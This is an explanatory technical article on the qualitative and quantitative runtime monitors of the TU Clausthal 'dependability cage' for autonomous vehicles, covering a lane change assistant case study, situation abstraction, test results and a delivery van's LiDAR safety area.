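# Qualitative and quantitative monitors in autonomous vehicles: telling incorrect behaviour from untested situations

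## What the two monitors do and why one is not enough

Runtime monitoring of an autonomous vehicle means checking the driving system with separate software while the vehicle is on the road. Since the mid-2010s, researchers at Clausthal University of Technology (TU Clausthal) in Germany have developed a pair of such monitors. The qualitative monitor checks whether the vehicle's behaviour meets its stated requirements. The quantitative monitor checks whether engineers covered the current situation during development. If either raises an alarm, the vehicle can switch to a safer mode of driving and store data about the event for its developers.

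An automated car in light highway traffic should set off the qualitative monitor if, for example, it moves from the middle lane into the right-hand lane just where an on-ramp joins. Its requirements forbid this because drivers coming off the ramp tend to watch the right-hand lane and may miss a car entering it from the other side. The behaviour is wrong even though the traffic is ordinary and the car has passed many tests in it. The quantitative monitor should go off if the car comes up behind a slower vehicle, in a pattern of traffic that occurred in none of its tests, and stays behind. Staying behind breaks no requirement and may well be the safest thing to do, but nobody has checked how the software behaves in such traffic, so one acceptable decision is weak evidence that the next will be acceptable.

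### The lane change assistant

In *Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles through Seamless Integration of System Development*, Mauritz (2019) works through problems of this kind using a lane change assistant as the example. The assistant is part of an industrial highway pilot, a system that follows highway traffic towards a destination without a human steering. The assistant uses sensor data to build a representation of the road and surrounding vehicles, assesses whether a change to the left or right is possible and worthwhile, and plans the manoeuvre. Its developers intended it only for highways because rural and urban traffic is more complex.

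Some of its requirements describe abilities. The car must merge within the last 100 m before a lane ends, take an exit within 100 m of the start of the off-ramp, and flash its indicator at least one second before it moves sideways. Others prohibit lane changes below 10 m/s, in curves with a radius under 125 m, from a position more than 0.4 m off the lane centre, or towards an area beside an on-ramp.

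A behaviour check has the same errors and gaps as the requirements it is based on. For example, two of these requirements conflict if read literally. One requires lane changes in traffic jams that flow at less than 5 m/s, while the other forbids them whenever the car drives below 10 m/s. Mauritz's commentary limits the 10 m/s rule to normal traffic, but the rule itself does not state that condition. A monitor that followed the wording would raise an alarm at almost every lane change in a jam.

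### Why tests leave situations uncovered

Engineers could completely specify the surroundings of older vehicle electronics. Electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep a skidding car on course, interacts only with components inside the vehicle, and its designers know what every signal means. Mauritz calls this the closed-world assumption. A lane change assistant works under the open-world assumption, where some aspects of its environment become known only during operation. His examples are a wrong-way driver in the left lane and a motorboat lying on the road. If the vehicle models in a simulator can move only in the intended direction of travel, no simulated test will contain the wrong-way driver. Even a complete list of situations would go out of date as new kinds of vehicles and objects appeared.

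The TU Clausthal research group poster *Dependable and Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* lists three sources of unexpected critical scenarios: an incomplete description of the environment, a specification with deliberate and accidental omissions, and a conflict between the design specification and what a learning system does.

Driving more test kilometres is of limited help. Mauritz collects three published estimates of the test distance needed to approve an autonomous vehicle: 240 million km, 6.6 billion km and 8.8 billion miles. They differ by a factor of about sixty, so no single figure seems reliable. By July 2018, Waymo's test fleet had driven some 8 million miles on public roads, about a twentieth of the lowest estimate and less than a thousandth of the highest. Any change to the system also means repeating at least a third of the original test effort. *Connected Dependability Cage*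 (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) still uses a figure of 6.62 billion km for functions such as highway driving.

Larger fleets narrow that gap, but they do not resolve Mauritz's other objection, that distance is a poor measure of variety. A car driven only on one straight rural road with little traffic may have an excellent failure rate, but an assessor can infer almost nothing from it about how the car would handle a crowded motorway interchange. Simulation lets engineers choose how varied the tests are and repeat any test exactly. Its results apply to the road only as far as the models of sensors, vehicles and other drivers resemble the real ones.

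A runtime monitor observes a system as it runs and evaluates predefined properties on what it observes. Unlike proof methods, which aim to cover every possible run of a program, it checks only the current run, so its designers need not list in advance every situation the car might meet. The drawback is that it can give a verdict only once the car is already in the situation. The monitor also needs its own standard to check against. A second copy of the lane change assistant would not provide one, because both copies would make the same decision from the same software error, and comparing them would reveal only random hardware faults.

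### Two definitions

Mauritz uses two such standards. *Qualitative properties* are conditions that the vehicle system must always meet to count as correct and safe. Each condition is either satisfied or violated, and he leaves probabilistic estimates of safety out of the work. The ban on changing lanes beside an on-ramp is one example.

The *quantitative scope* is the set of contexts in which engineers have established their statements about the system's correctness and safety. Suppose the assistant passes a simulated test in which it overtakes one slow car on an otherwise empty three-lane highway. So far, the statement "it behaves correctly" has been established only for the situations that occurred in that test.

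"Quantitative" therefore refers here to how far a claim extends, and seems closer to the quantifier of logic ("for all situations in this set") than to measurement. Both monitors give a yes or no as their basic verdict, and the quantitative monitor's is whether engineers tested the situation. The term is likely to confuse readers from runtime verification, where a quantitative semantics usually assigns a number to how strongly a run satisfies a formula. Mauritz points out the clash himself, citing work by Nenzi and colleagues on properties in space and time.

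### How the verdicts depend on each other

The qualitative monitor checks the relation between a situation and the action the driving system selects in it, but not whether the requirements make sense for that situation. In *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021) state that the monitor evaluates behaviour assuming that the situation and environment conform to the requirements specification. Aslam and colleagues (2026) state the same assumption.

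A rule written for one-way traffic might permit a change to the left if the next vehicle ahead in that lane is at least 100 m away. If a wrong-way driver is 100 m ahead in that lane and both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the gap closes in under two seconds. The lane change still satisfies the rule, so the qualitative monitor reports correct behaviour, but the quantitative monitor finds no tested situation with an oncoming vehicle and raises an alarm.

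It can do so only if its description of the situation includes the direction of travel. Both monitors use the same simplified description, which Mauritz derives from the terms of the requirements, so both lack whatever the requirements leave out. The second monitor therefore helps when nobody has tested a rule in a given situation, but it does little about a property of the world that the requirements never name. This is probably the most important limit of the arrangement for the designer.

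The quantitative monitor is not enough on its own, even if the car drives normally only where tests have succeeded and cautiously elsewhere, because passing a test does not guarantee how the car will behave later. Mauritz describes the driving function as nondeterministic because its internal state depends on the preceding situations and actions, and sensors, actuators and control units differ slightly between vehicles. The same traffic can therefore lead to the expected manoeuvre on one occasion and a different one on another. The car could make the forbidden lane change by the on-ramp even in thoroughly tested traffic, and only a check on its behaviour would catch the error.

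An alarm from the quantitative monitor is also weaker evidence of danger than one from the qualitative monitor, since the car may be behaving correctly in a new situation. Many situations satisfy every assumption in the requirements but are absent from the tests, and the quantitative monitor will flag those too. The quantitative monitor can show where testing supports the qualitative verdict, but a verdict without that support may still be right. Mauritz counts the vehicle as safe in its current situation only if both verdicts are favourable.

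### Faults, and hazards without a fault

No part of the car has broken in either of the opening cases, and safety standards treat such cases separately from faults. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed control unit or a software defect. It prescribes a safety life cycle in which manufacturers analyse hazards, assess their risk, derive safety requirements and show that the product meets them. As Mauritz reads it, the standard doesn't cover how well a function performs when everything works as designed, and it relies on a human driver as the permanent fallback.

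ISO 21448 fills part of that space. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise although nothing has failed, such as when the perception software overlooks an object in the car's path. Mauritz wrote while the standard was still in preparation; ISO published the full version in 2022. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether developers know them and whether they are hazardous. Developers are to reduce the risk in the known hazardous area and to search for unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable.

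The quantitative monitor continues some of that search during everyday driving, but its categories do not match the standard's exactly. It cannot distinguish an unknown hazardous scenario from an unknown harmless one. Its definition of "known" is also narrower, because its reference set contains only situations from tests that the car passed. If the car fails in a scenario, the monitor should therefore report that scenario as untested, even if developers know it well.

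### The dependability cage

The two monitors are part of an architecture called the dependability cage, which reads only the inputs and outputs of the monitored function (the part of the driving system under supervision). Two abstraction components translate these data into the terms used in the requirements. They turn a stream of positions and speeds into an abstract situation, such as "fast vehicle approaching from behind in the left lane", and a planned path into an abstract action, such as "change to the left lane".

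The qualitative monitor has two parts. The abstract function computes which actions the requirements permit in the current abstract situation, and the conformity oracle checks whether the selected action is one of them. The quantitative monitor compares the abstract situation with the tested situation knowledge, a store of the distinct situations that occurred in successful tests. An alarm from either monitor can trigger the fail-operational reaction, which brings the vehicle into a state of acceptable risk, perhaps by reducing its functions or stopping it. At the same time, a recorder saves data that developers can use to find the error or write a new test.

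Mauritz specified the monitors and the logging in detail but left the choice of reaction out of his thesis because he considered it too complex a problem. He gives the example of a full stop, which can cause a collision on a highway if another car follows closely. The later cage papers had to supply the component that chooses the reaction. The "connected" version of the cage adds a remote control centre, from which a human operator can change the driving mode or stop the vehicle.

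### From simulation results to a test car

Checks on behaviour predate these two monitors. In 2011 Heckmann and colleagues described "safety cages" that checked whether a function's outputs were plausible in the current driving situation and restricted or blocked them if not. The Clausthal work, which began with papers between 2014 and 2016, linked such checks to the test record. Carmakers were trying to move tests from the road into simulation, but it was unclear how the results would transfer back. In *From Simulation to Operation*, Mauritz, Howar and Rausch (2015) therefore proposed generating monitors from specifications, test scenarios and simulated components, and running them on the road to identify untested situations.

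Aniculaesei, Grieser and colleagues (2018) introduced the dependability cage under that name in *Towards a Holistic Software Systems Engineering Approach for Dependable Autonomous Systems*. Mauritz notes that this paper published some of his thesis material in advance, so the idea and the thesis are not independent.

Progress was faster on the qualitative monitor than on the quantitative one. By 2021 Rausch and colleagues could report that it had worked on an industrial highway pilot prototype with data from German highways, but they were still looking for an efficient way to recognise unknown sensor input for the quantitative monitor. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (2023) describes the same need. Two vehicle projects reported that year used only the qualitative monitor. According to *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe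 Automated Driving* (2023), the VanAssist project did not implement the quantitative monitor, and *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023) attributes its absence from the LogiSmile project to the project's focus.

The names changed as the work moved towards perception software that learns from data. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a "function monitor" and a "situation monitor", and says the situation monitor is the same as the earlier quantitative monitor. Aslam and colleagues, who tested both monitors on a vehicle, keep the name "function monitor" for the qualitative monitor but call the quantitative one the "anomaly monitor".

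Aslam and colleagues changed what the monitors check as well as their names. They argue that nobody can write an exhaustive specification for a learned perception system, since no engineer can define at the level of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. Their function monitor therefore checks whether several perception models agree, and their anomaly monitor looks for objects foreign to the training data. Mauritz's quantitative monitor compared whole traffic situations with a list of passed tests. It would flag ordinary cars in an untested arrangement, while the anomaly monitor might not, so results for one version do not automatically apply to the other.

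## Choosing what to monitor and how to describe a situation

The designer of the two monitors first has to choose which function to monitor, because every later verdict applies only to that part of the vehicle. Mauritz divides an autonomous vehicle into an input segment (the sensors and the software that turns their signals into a model of the surroundings), a process segment that plans the behaviour, and an output segment that carries out the plan through the engine, steering and brakes. The monitored function can be larger or smaller than the process segment. For the lane change assistant, he placed one interface just before the software that assesses the traffic situation and the other just after the assistant has picked a target point on the road. Object detection and steering are therefore outside the monitored function.

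The monitors read only inputs and outputs, so Mauritz could apply them to the assistant without having its source code.

### What the interfaces have to supply

The interfaces must deliver everything that the requirements mention, because a missing signal can cause false alarms or go unnoticed. In Mauritz's case study, the assistant's requirements restrict lane changes near ramps, but the assistant did not pass on the ramps' positions or lengths. The monitor therefore classified three off-ramp tests as unsafe, although a project partner who checked them by hand had passed all three. In three more tests, the monitor failed to recognise an on-ramp but still reported correct behaviour because the car happened to comply.

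Engineers can monitor only software that runs in its original form during the simulated tests, because the simulator replaces the rest with models. If one model represents the actuators, the vehicle dynamics and the road surface together, the simulation provides no brake signal for a monitor to read.

Mauritz also requires that monitoring not change the system's functions, timing or source code, or make the vehicle less dependable. The only exception is an intervention after the system has violated its specification. Control units in production cars have little spare capacity, so he suggests running the monitors on a separate processor or in idle slots of the schedule. His own monitors ran on a second computer connected to the first by Ethernet.

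The function must be the same in the simulator and on the road. Signals may travel through shared memory in the simulator and over a data bus in the car, for example, but the same components in the same version must sit between the interfaces. Otherwise the passed tests were run on a different program. In one test the assistant failed to cross a convoy to reach an off-ramp, and its developers fixed the fault in a later version. Under Mauritz's rule, situations recorded with the old version do not count as tested for the new one until engineers rerun the tests, even if those situations contain no convoy and no ramp. This is strict, but a small change in planning software can affect behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault it repairs. Rerunning his 24 tests takes less than 15 minutes, but a suite that covered real traffic well would take far longer.

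### From a requirement to an abstract situation

Mauritz uses an example to show how the terms of an abstract situation come from the requirements. In this example, when the system plans a lane change to the left, it must "consider" fast objects in the neighbouring lane that approach from behind at a relative speed of at least 5 m/s.

A program cannot check whether a car "considers" something, so the engineer first rewrites the sentence in a fixed pattern of an action and its conditions. The rewritten rule is that the car must not change to the left lane if a vehicle is in that lane, is behind the car, and is at least 5 m/s faster. Each condition concerns one property of one object. To fit the pattern, the engineer has to spell out things the original author took for granted, such as that "fast" refers to relative speed.

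The next step is to collect the types, which are the kinds of object and value in the sentence. Here they include vehicles, lanes, relative positions and relative speeds. A lane can be Left, Ego or Right, where "ego" is the field's term for the automated car and its lane. The 5 m/s limit splits relative speed into two bands, LOWER and HIGHER, so 4.1 m/s becomes LOWER and 5.0 m/s becomes HIGHER. If another requirement has a 10 m/s limit, the HIGHER band splits in two, making three bands in total.

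Relations such as "in", "behind" and "faster than" then connect the types in a formula:

(∃ y ∈ Vehicle: lane(y) = Left ∧ position(y) = Behind ∧ relativeSpeed(y) = HIGHER) → ¬LaneChange(Left)

The formula means that the car must not change to the left lane if some vehicle y is in that lane, behind the car and in the higher speed band. It is written in typed first-order logic. "First-order" means that a formula can refer to some or all objects of a kind, and "typed" means that y can stand only for a vehicle, so a formula cannot refer to the relative speed of a lane marking. Propositional logic is simpler and can express that a zone beside the car is occupied, but it cannot track individual vehicles and their relations to each other. The sensors report a finite number of vehicles in each processing cycle, so a program can check the formula with a loop.

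The formula Mauritz gives for this requirement is broader because it covers every lane and omits the condition "behind". Taken literally, it would forbid a move into the left lane when a car ahead in that lane is pulling away at 6 m/s. This is probably a mistake, but a monitor built from the formula would raise needless alarms.

While the car drives, the input abstraction computes these values in every cycle. It compares a vehicle's coordinates with the lane edges to find its lane, and with the front and rear ends of the ego car to find its relative position. It finds the speed band from the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. A truck 40 m behind the ego car in the left lane, driving at 31 m/s while the ego car drives at 25 m/s, becomes (Left, Behind, HIGHER). The output abstraction checks which lane contains the assistant's target point and outputs Left, Ego or Right. If it outputs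 Left in this example, the car is about to break the rule, and the abstract function and conformity oracle can detect this from the abstract values.

Engineers also have to decide how to interpret unclear data. The assistant treated lane markings of unknown type as absent and allowed lane changes across them, while the monitor treated them as markings that the car must not cross. This difference alone caused two tests to fail.

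### What the abstraction must preserve

An abstraction throws information away, and the danger is that it throws away the difference between a safe situation and an unsafe one. Mauritz states a soundness property to exclude this. Let s₁ and s₂ be two situations as the driving system reports them, and let f be the abstraction. The function c_S judges a reported situation as safe or unsafe, and c_A does the same for an abstract one. Then, for all s₁ and s₂:

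c_A(f(s₁)) = c_A(f(s₂)) ⇔ c_S(s₁) = c_S(s₂)

Two abstract situations must receive the same judgement exactly when the original situations do. If f turns s₁ and s₂ into the same abstract situation, c_A gives both the same judgement, so the originals must be equally safe. The formula as written is slightly too weak, because it would still hold if c_A swapped "safe" and "unsafe" everywhere. An assessor should ask for c_A(f(s)) = c_S(s), which seems to be what Mauritz means.

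Suppose a description contains only lane, relative position and speed band, and the car wants to change to the left lane. In one case, a vehicle in that lane is 100 m behind and 4 m/s faster, so it would close the gap in 25 seconds. In the other, the vehicle is 4 m behind at the same relative speed and would close the gap in one second. Both cases are described as (Left, Behind, LOWER), and the rule about fast vehicles permits the lane change in both, although it is reasonable in the first and dangerous in the second. If the assistant has passed a test with the 100 m gap, the quantitative monitor will also report the 4 m gap as tested, and the car will make a dangerous lane change without either monitor flagging it.

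Adding distance to the description separates the two cases. Mauritz's full list of attributes does include it, with the values "sufficient" and "insufficient".

Nobody can check the soundness property exhaustively, since that would require a correct safety judgement for every possible situation. Mauritz instead checks it indirectly, by looking for incorrect behaviour in abstract situations that the car has already passed in a test. He takes any such case as a sign that the abstraction has merged situations it should have kept apart. He found none in simulated random traffic or in recordings from the German motorways A2 and A39.

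This result is weak evidence because there were few opportunities for a contradiction. Only 0.68% of the situations in the A2 recording and 1.57% of those in the A39 recording matched a tested one, compared with 12% to 17% in the simulations. The check also cannot find the error in the example above. "Incorrect" here means that the assistant chose an action outside the permitted set, which depends only on the abstract situation. A contradiction therefore appears only if the assistant chooses a permitted action in the test and a forbidden one later, and with the 4 m gap it chooses a permitted action both times. The absence of contradictions is some evidence that the assistant acted consistently within each abstract situation, but little evidence about whether the description separates safe from unsafe.

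### How fine the description should be

A detailed description is better for soundness, but the more detailed it is, the less of it a test suite can cover. Lane and relative position form a grid of three lanes by three rows, with the ego car in the middle cell and eight zones around it for other vehicles. (Mauritz counts seven zones, but his grid has eight.) The last column shows how much of each description a test suite could cover if it produced 77 distinct situations, the number that Mauritz's usable hand-made tests yielded. The calculation assumes that each zone holds at most one vehicle.

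| What the description contains | States per zone | Possible situations | Most that 77 could cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zone empty or occupied | 2 | 2⁸ = 256 | 30% |
| The same, with two speed bands | 3 | 3⁸ = 6,561 | 1.2% |
| The same, with two distance bands | 5 | 5⁸ = 390,625 | 0.02% |

If the description records only occupancy, a car closing in from behind at 15 m/s looks the same as one dropping back. Passing one test with the receding car would then mark the dangerous case as tested too. Adding relative speed distinguishes the two cases but multiplies the number of situations by about 26. Adding distance, which the soundness example showed to be necessary, multiplies it by another 60, so almost any real traffic will look new.

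Attributes of the road as a whole increase the total much less than attributes of each zone, because their values appear once per situation instead of once per zone. For example, recording whether the road bends sharply only doubles the total in the middle row, from 6,561 to 13,122.

Mauritz's actual description is more detailed than the last row of the table. Four two-valued entries cover general conditions, including the car's speed and its offset from the lane centre. For each of three lanes, the description also records the curvature, the markings on both sides, the presence of a ramp and the type of lane. Even without other vehicles, these definitions allow about 1.8 million combinations, though most cannot occur on a real road because, for instance, neighbouring lanes share a marking.

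Real traffic uses only a small part of such a space, but that part can still contain many more situations than a small test suite covers. The A2 recording lasted less than six minutes and contained 1,078 distinct situations, or about three new ones per second. Matches with the hand-made tests were rarer on the A2 than on the two-lane A39. Mauritz attributes this to the A2 having three lanes in each direction, while the tests all used two-lane roads. The extra lane may make no difference to a particular manoeuvre, but the situation still counts as new in an exact comparison.

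He chooses the level of detail by drawing a boundary only where a requirement contains a limit. Rausch and colleagues likewise derive the types and values from the requirements and dependability criteria. Engineers can then read an abstract situation in familiar terms and don't have to invent thresholds. But the rule can still give a poor level of detail. Relative speeds of 4.9 m/s and −20 m/s both count as LOWER, although one car is catching up and the other is falling behind. Changing a requirement from 5 to 6 m/s would also change which situations count as tested, even if the driving software stayed the same.

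Test results can help correct the choice of bands. If the assistant passes a test at one end of a band and fails at the other, the band is too wide. Merging two values probably loses little if the requirements and test results are the same for both.

### What both monitors miss

Neither monitor's verdict reflects anything the abstract situation omits. The description in Mauritz's case study omits the direction of travel, so a wrong-way driver in the left lane is recorded as a vehicle in front in the LOWER speed band, just as an ordinary slow car would be. If the tests included a slow car in that position and the rest of the scene matched, the quantitative monitor would report the situation as tested.

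The description also omits the kind of object. If the perception software detects a motorboat lying on the road, the description records it as a slow vehicle, which may be good enough for avoiding it. If the software misses the boat, the description records the zone as empty, and both monitors evaluate the car's behaviour as if the road were clear.

Mauritz provides an out-of-range value that can expose cases the requirements did not foresee, such as a position that fits none of the categories. It does not help with relative speed, because the two bands together cover every number, so an oncoming car at −60 m/s is classified as LOWER. A designer could add a limit for implausible speeds, but would have to think of oncoming traffic first.

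The monitors cannot detect perception errors because they use the same model of the surroundings as the assistant. If the radar misses a car in the left lane, the assistant plans for an empty lane and the monitors check the plan on the same assumption. Even a small error can matter near a limit. If a vehicle approaches at 5.2 m/s but the sensors report 4.8 m/s, the rule about fast vehicles is not applied. Mauritz's simulations could not expose such errors because they supplied the software with exact positions instead of noisy sensor data.

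He answers that engineers must verify sensors, actuators and their software by other methods, such as tests with the real hardware. A favourable verdict applies to the whole vehicle only if those parts work correctly. He also calls for several types of sensor, so that software can compare their data and detect a faulty one. This works well for independent failures, but it helps less if bad weather degrades several sensors at once, or if the software that combines their data cannot represent the object in front of the car.

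Engineers can add missing objects and properties by revising the requirements and rebuilding the description from them. But they have to notice the gap first, and the cage's recordings are of little help with that. If neither monitor raises an alarm about the wrong-way driver, the cage stores nothing. Even if one does, the log contains only an abstract situation with a slow car in it. Mauritz relies on engineers who review simulations and test drives to find dangerous behaviour that the monitors missed. He also suggests that future versions record raw sensor data, which would be more useful to those engineers.

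Aniculăesei (2022), in *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, addresses part of this gap by proposing that engineers state their assumptions about the surroundings during design and derive separate monitors from them. Monitors built from system requirements cannot detect that an assumption has failed if nobody wrote it down. In a case study on estimating a vehicle's speed, Aniculăesei built monitors for assumptions about GPS error, road slope and acceleration. For the lane change assistant, a monitor for the assumption that all traffic moves in the same direction would detect the wrong-way driver, provided the interface supplied each vehicle's heading. A monitor for the assumption that only road vehicles use the motorway would detect the boat, but only if the perception software could tell that the boat was not a road vehicle. The method still depends on engineers thinking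 of the right assumptions.

Designers can also move the input interface closer to the sensors. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* applies the situation monitor to the input of the perception subsystem, and Rausch and colleagues also propose a quantitative monitor for perception. This makes some perception errors detectable, but the designer can no longer describe the situation compactly in terms of lanes, zones and speed bands, because those values exist only after perception has interpreted the sensor data. The monitor has to work with something much closer to raw images.

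## Building the monitor that checks behaviour

A qualitative monitor can check only written requirements, so its design depends on the kind of requirement available. Mauritz had a list of driving rules for the lane change assistant. The later delivery vehicles had one broad requirement, not to hit anything, and their monitor checked it by watching an area around the vehicle. Nobody can write a complete specification for learned perception software, so the most recent monitors compare the outputs of several perception models instead.

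### Checking a manoeuvre against written rules

Mauritz defines correct behaviour with a single condition:

for all x: f_O(f_S(x)) ∈ f_A(f_I(x))

| Symbol | Meaning | In the lane change assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | A situation as the driving system represents it | Lanes, positions and speeds at one moment |
| f_S | The monitored function, which selects an action | Picks a target point on the road |
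| f_O | The output abstraction | Turns the target point into Left, Ego or Right |
| f_I | The input abstraction | Turns positions and speeds into an abstract situation |
| f_A | The abstract function, which returns a set of permitted actions | Returns, for example, {Ego, Right} |
| ∈ | "Is a member of", the test that the conformity oracle performs | Gives True or False |

The action the assistant selects, once translated into abstract terms, must be one that the requirements permit in that situation. The abstract function returns a set of actions because the requirements usually permit several. It is much simpler than the assistant because it does not have to find the best one.

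For example, say the car is in the middle lane, the truck from earlier is closing in from behind in the left lane, (Left, Behind, HIGHER) in abstract terms, and an on-ramp joins the right-hand lane just ahead. The abstract function starts with every possible action, {Left, Ego, Right}, and goes through the formulas one at a time, removing the action a formula forbids whenever its condition holds. The rule about fast vehicles removes Left and the rule about on-ramps removes Right, which leaves {Ego}. If the assistant has placed its target point in the left lane, the output abstraction returns Left. Left is not in {Ego}, so the oracle returns False and the monitor raises an alarm. If the target point were in the car's own lane, the oracle would return True.

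The computation needed for the check grows with the number of formulas multiplied by the number of conditions in each, so a list of this kind takes little computation. The monitor repeats the check in every processing cycle, which might last 10 ms. It therefore tests one x at a time, although the assistant must satisfy the formulas "for all x".

Some functions, such as a controller that outputs a steering angle, have too many possible actions to list. For these, Mauritz has the abstract function keep a list of required actions and a list of forbidden ones. If the required list has any entries, the selected action must be on it. If that list is empty, any action not on the forbidden list is allowed.

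Implemented literally, this scheme can miss contradictions between rules. When several rules require an action, the abstract function keeps only the actions that satisfy all of them. If one rule requires a change to the left and another a change to the right, the list of required actions is empty. Mauritz takes an empty list as a sign of contradictory requirements, but the oracle also treats it as meaning that nothing is required, so a contradiction would switch off both rules without an alarm. The oracle does check for actions that are both required and forbidden, but this check finds nothing when the required list is empty. A separate flag for contradictions would solve the problem.

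Rules can also fail because they ignore the stage of a manoeuvre. The requirements prohibit lane changes when the car is more than 0.4 m from the lane centre. Every lane change takes the car past that limit, so the first version of the monitor classified all lane changes as unsafe, including correct ones. Mauritz rewrote the rule so that it no longer applied once a lane change had begun.

The method cannot check some other rules at all. For example, the car must flash its indicator for at least a second before it moves sideways, but a formula cannot express a duration because it describes a single moment. Mauritz notes that this would require a temporal version of first-order logic, which his monitor does not have.

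### Using the monitor to judge tests

The same monitor can evaluate simulated tests automatically. It checks every cycle of the simulated drive and fails the test if the assistant selects a forbidden action in any cycle. Mauritz ran 24 hand-made tests this way, and a project partner judged the same tests by comparing the car's behaviour with the expected behaviour.

| | Partner passed the test | Partner failed the test |
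| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor passed the test | 14 | 2 |
| Monitor failed the test | 8 | 0 |

No test failed both assessments. Of the eight tests that only the monitor marked as failed, five were false alarms caused by the missing ramp data and unknown lane markings already described. Mauritz attributes the other three to real faults in how the assistant carried out lane changes. In each, the assistant broke at least one requirement for more than 100 cycles, or about three to four seconds. The partner's manual assessment checked whether the expected manoeuvre took place, so a lane change that broke a rule along the way could still pass.

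The opposite error occurred in the two tests that the partner marked as failed but for which the monitor recorded no violation. In one, the car was supposed to move from the middle lane through a convoy to an off-ramp, but it never changed lanes. In the other, the highway pilot could not take up the starting position, which was slightly off the lane centre, so the test did not run as planned.

The monitor accepts the missed exit because all its formulas prohibit lane changes, and none removes Ego from the permitted set. Staying in lane is therefore always acceptable, and an assistant that never changed lanes would pass every test. The specification does describe abilities, such as taking an exit, but Mauritz treats none of its requirements as demanding a particular action in a particular situation.

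Adding a rule that requires the vehicle to take the exit would not be enough. If the gaps in the convoy are too short, the rules about other vehicles remove Right while the new rule requires it, and the monitor reports a contradiction. The sensible manoeuvre is probably to slow down and move over behind the convoy, but the abstract actions specify only lanes, not speeds. The obligation also applies to the approach to the exit as a whole, so at any single moment it is acceptable not to have changed lanes yet.

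A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* argues that an automated vehicle needs both from SAE Level 3 upwards, where the system takes over watching the road from the driver. Mauritz's monitor checks only safety properties. In simulation, engineers can also check at the end of each test whether the expected manoeuvre took place. On the road, there is no test script to specify the expected manoeuvre, though the planned route could do so for exits and merges.

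Mauritz advises against using the monitor to decide test results unsupervised until engineers have validated it against their own verdicts. Its verdicts differed from the engineers' in ten of 24 tests, so it was not yet validated, although better interface data and an agreed interpretation of lane markings would remove five of those differences.

### A safety area around the vehicle

Motorway lane rules are of little use to a van that delivers parcels in a city. The VanAssist project, which ran from 2018 to 2021, developed an automated electric van that drives ahead to meet the postman between delivery rounds. In the later LogiSmile project, the van was to serve as a mobile depot for a small delivery robot. Both projects used a test vehicle called PLUTO and the same kind of qualitative monitor.

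The VanAssist monitor checks two requirements:

- The driving system must not cause a collision between the vehicle and static obstacles.
- The driving system may operate only while the vehicle's camera supplies valid images.

To check for collisions, the monitor computes a safety area from the vehicle's current speed and steering angle. The inner part, the clear zone, corresponds to the vehicle's braking path. The focus zone adds a constant margin around the clear zone. On a straight course the area is a rectangle, and in a turn it becomes a segment of a circle. A component called the LiDAR detector checks both zones for obstacles, using laser scanners (LiDAR) that measure the distance to surrounding surfaces as a cloud of points.

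The focus zone contains the clear zone, so if the focus zone is empty, both are. An obstacle in the focus zone but outside the clear zone is close to the braking path but not in it. According to Aslam and colleagues, the focus zone sets the limit in normal automated driving, and the clear zone applies in restricted modes with a lower top speed.

The project papers do not give the braking values behind these zones, but a standard stopping-distance formula shows how such an area behaves:

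d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The table assumes a delay of 0.3 s, a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a margin of 1 m.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Clear zone | Focus zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 km/h | 0.4 m | 0.2 m | 0.6 m | 1.6 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.7 m | 3.1 m | 4.8 m | 5.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 19.3 m | 23.5 m | 24.5 m |

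The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the constant margin matters a great deal at walking pace and very little at 50 km/h. The result also depends heavily on the assumed deceleration. If a slippery road halves it to 2.5 m/s², the van needs 7.8 m to stop from 20 km/h. A monitor still set for a dry road brakes when the obstacle is 5.8 m away, and the van hits it at about 12 km/h. A designer cannot determine the state of the road from speed and steering angle alone, and so has to assume poor grip throughout or measure it.

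The calculation also covers only static obstacles. On the dry road, the van takes about 1.4 seconds to stop from 20 km/h. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 2.1 m in that time, twice the margin. Somebody who is outside the safety area when the monitor checks it can therefore be in front of the van before the van stops. The monitor may well react to the pedestrian, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that it will react early enough.

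Unlike Mauritz's monitor, which relies on the assistant's own model of the surroundings, the LiDAR detector works directly on the laser measurements and does not need to identify objects. If the driving system's perception software misses a parked car, the scanner still records points from it inside the safety area. If the detector and the driving system use the same scanner, however, a fault in it would affect both.

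For the camera requirement, the monitor calculates the sharpness of each image and classifies the image as invalid if the value falls below a threshold. This is a sensible test for a lens covered by leaves, but a weak test of validity in general. A camera that keeps repeating its last good frame would pass, because the image is sharp even though it shows a road the vehicle has already left. In thick fog, the monitor may reject a blurred image from a camera that works correctly.

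A van can satisfy the collision requirement by standing still indefinitely, so the safety area, like the lane rules, does not protect against a vehicle that fails to do its job.

### What the delivery trials found

The VanAssist team first tried the monitor on a one-eighth-scale model car, on an indoor track made of one-metre mats. The car made an emergency stop when there were obstacles in the safety area or leaves in front of the camera. A remote operator could see on a display what had triggered each stop.

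PLUTO was harder to monitor because its eight laser scanners and four cameras produced far more data and more noise, including "ghost points" where there was no object. The team first filtered out points by height to separate the road surface from objects standing on it, then grouped the remaining points into clusters so that isolated points no longer counted as obstacles.

On a test track in Braunschweig, the team drove PLUTO towards a static obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. They adjusted the safety area and the detector until the emergency stop halted the vehicle at least 1 m before the obstacle across that range. With the noise filter, PLUTO also drove several rounds of the track without an unnecessary stop. To test the camera check, they held a piece of cloth in front of the lens and tuned the thresholds for each camera and for outdoor light.

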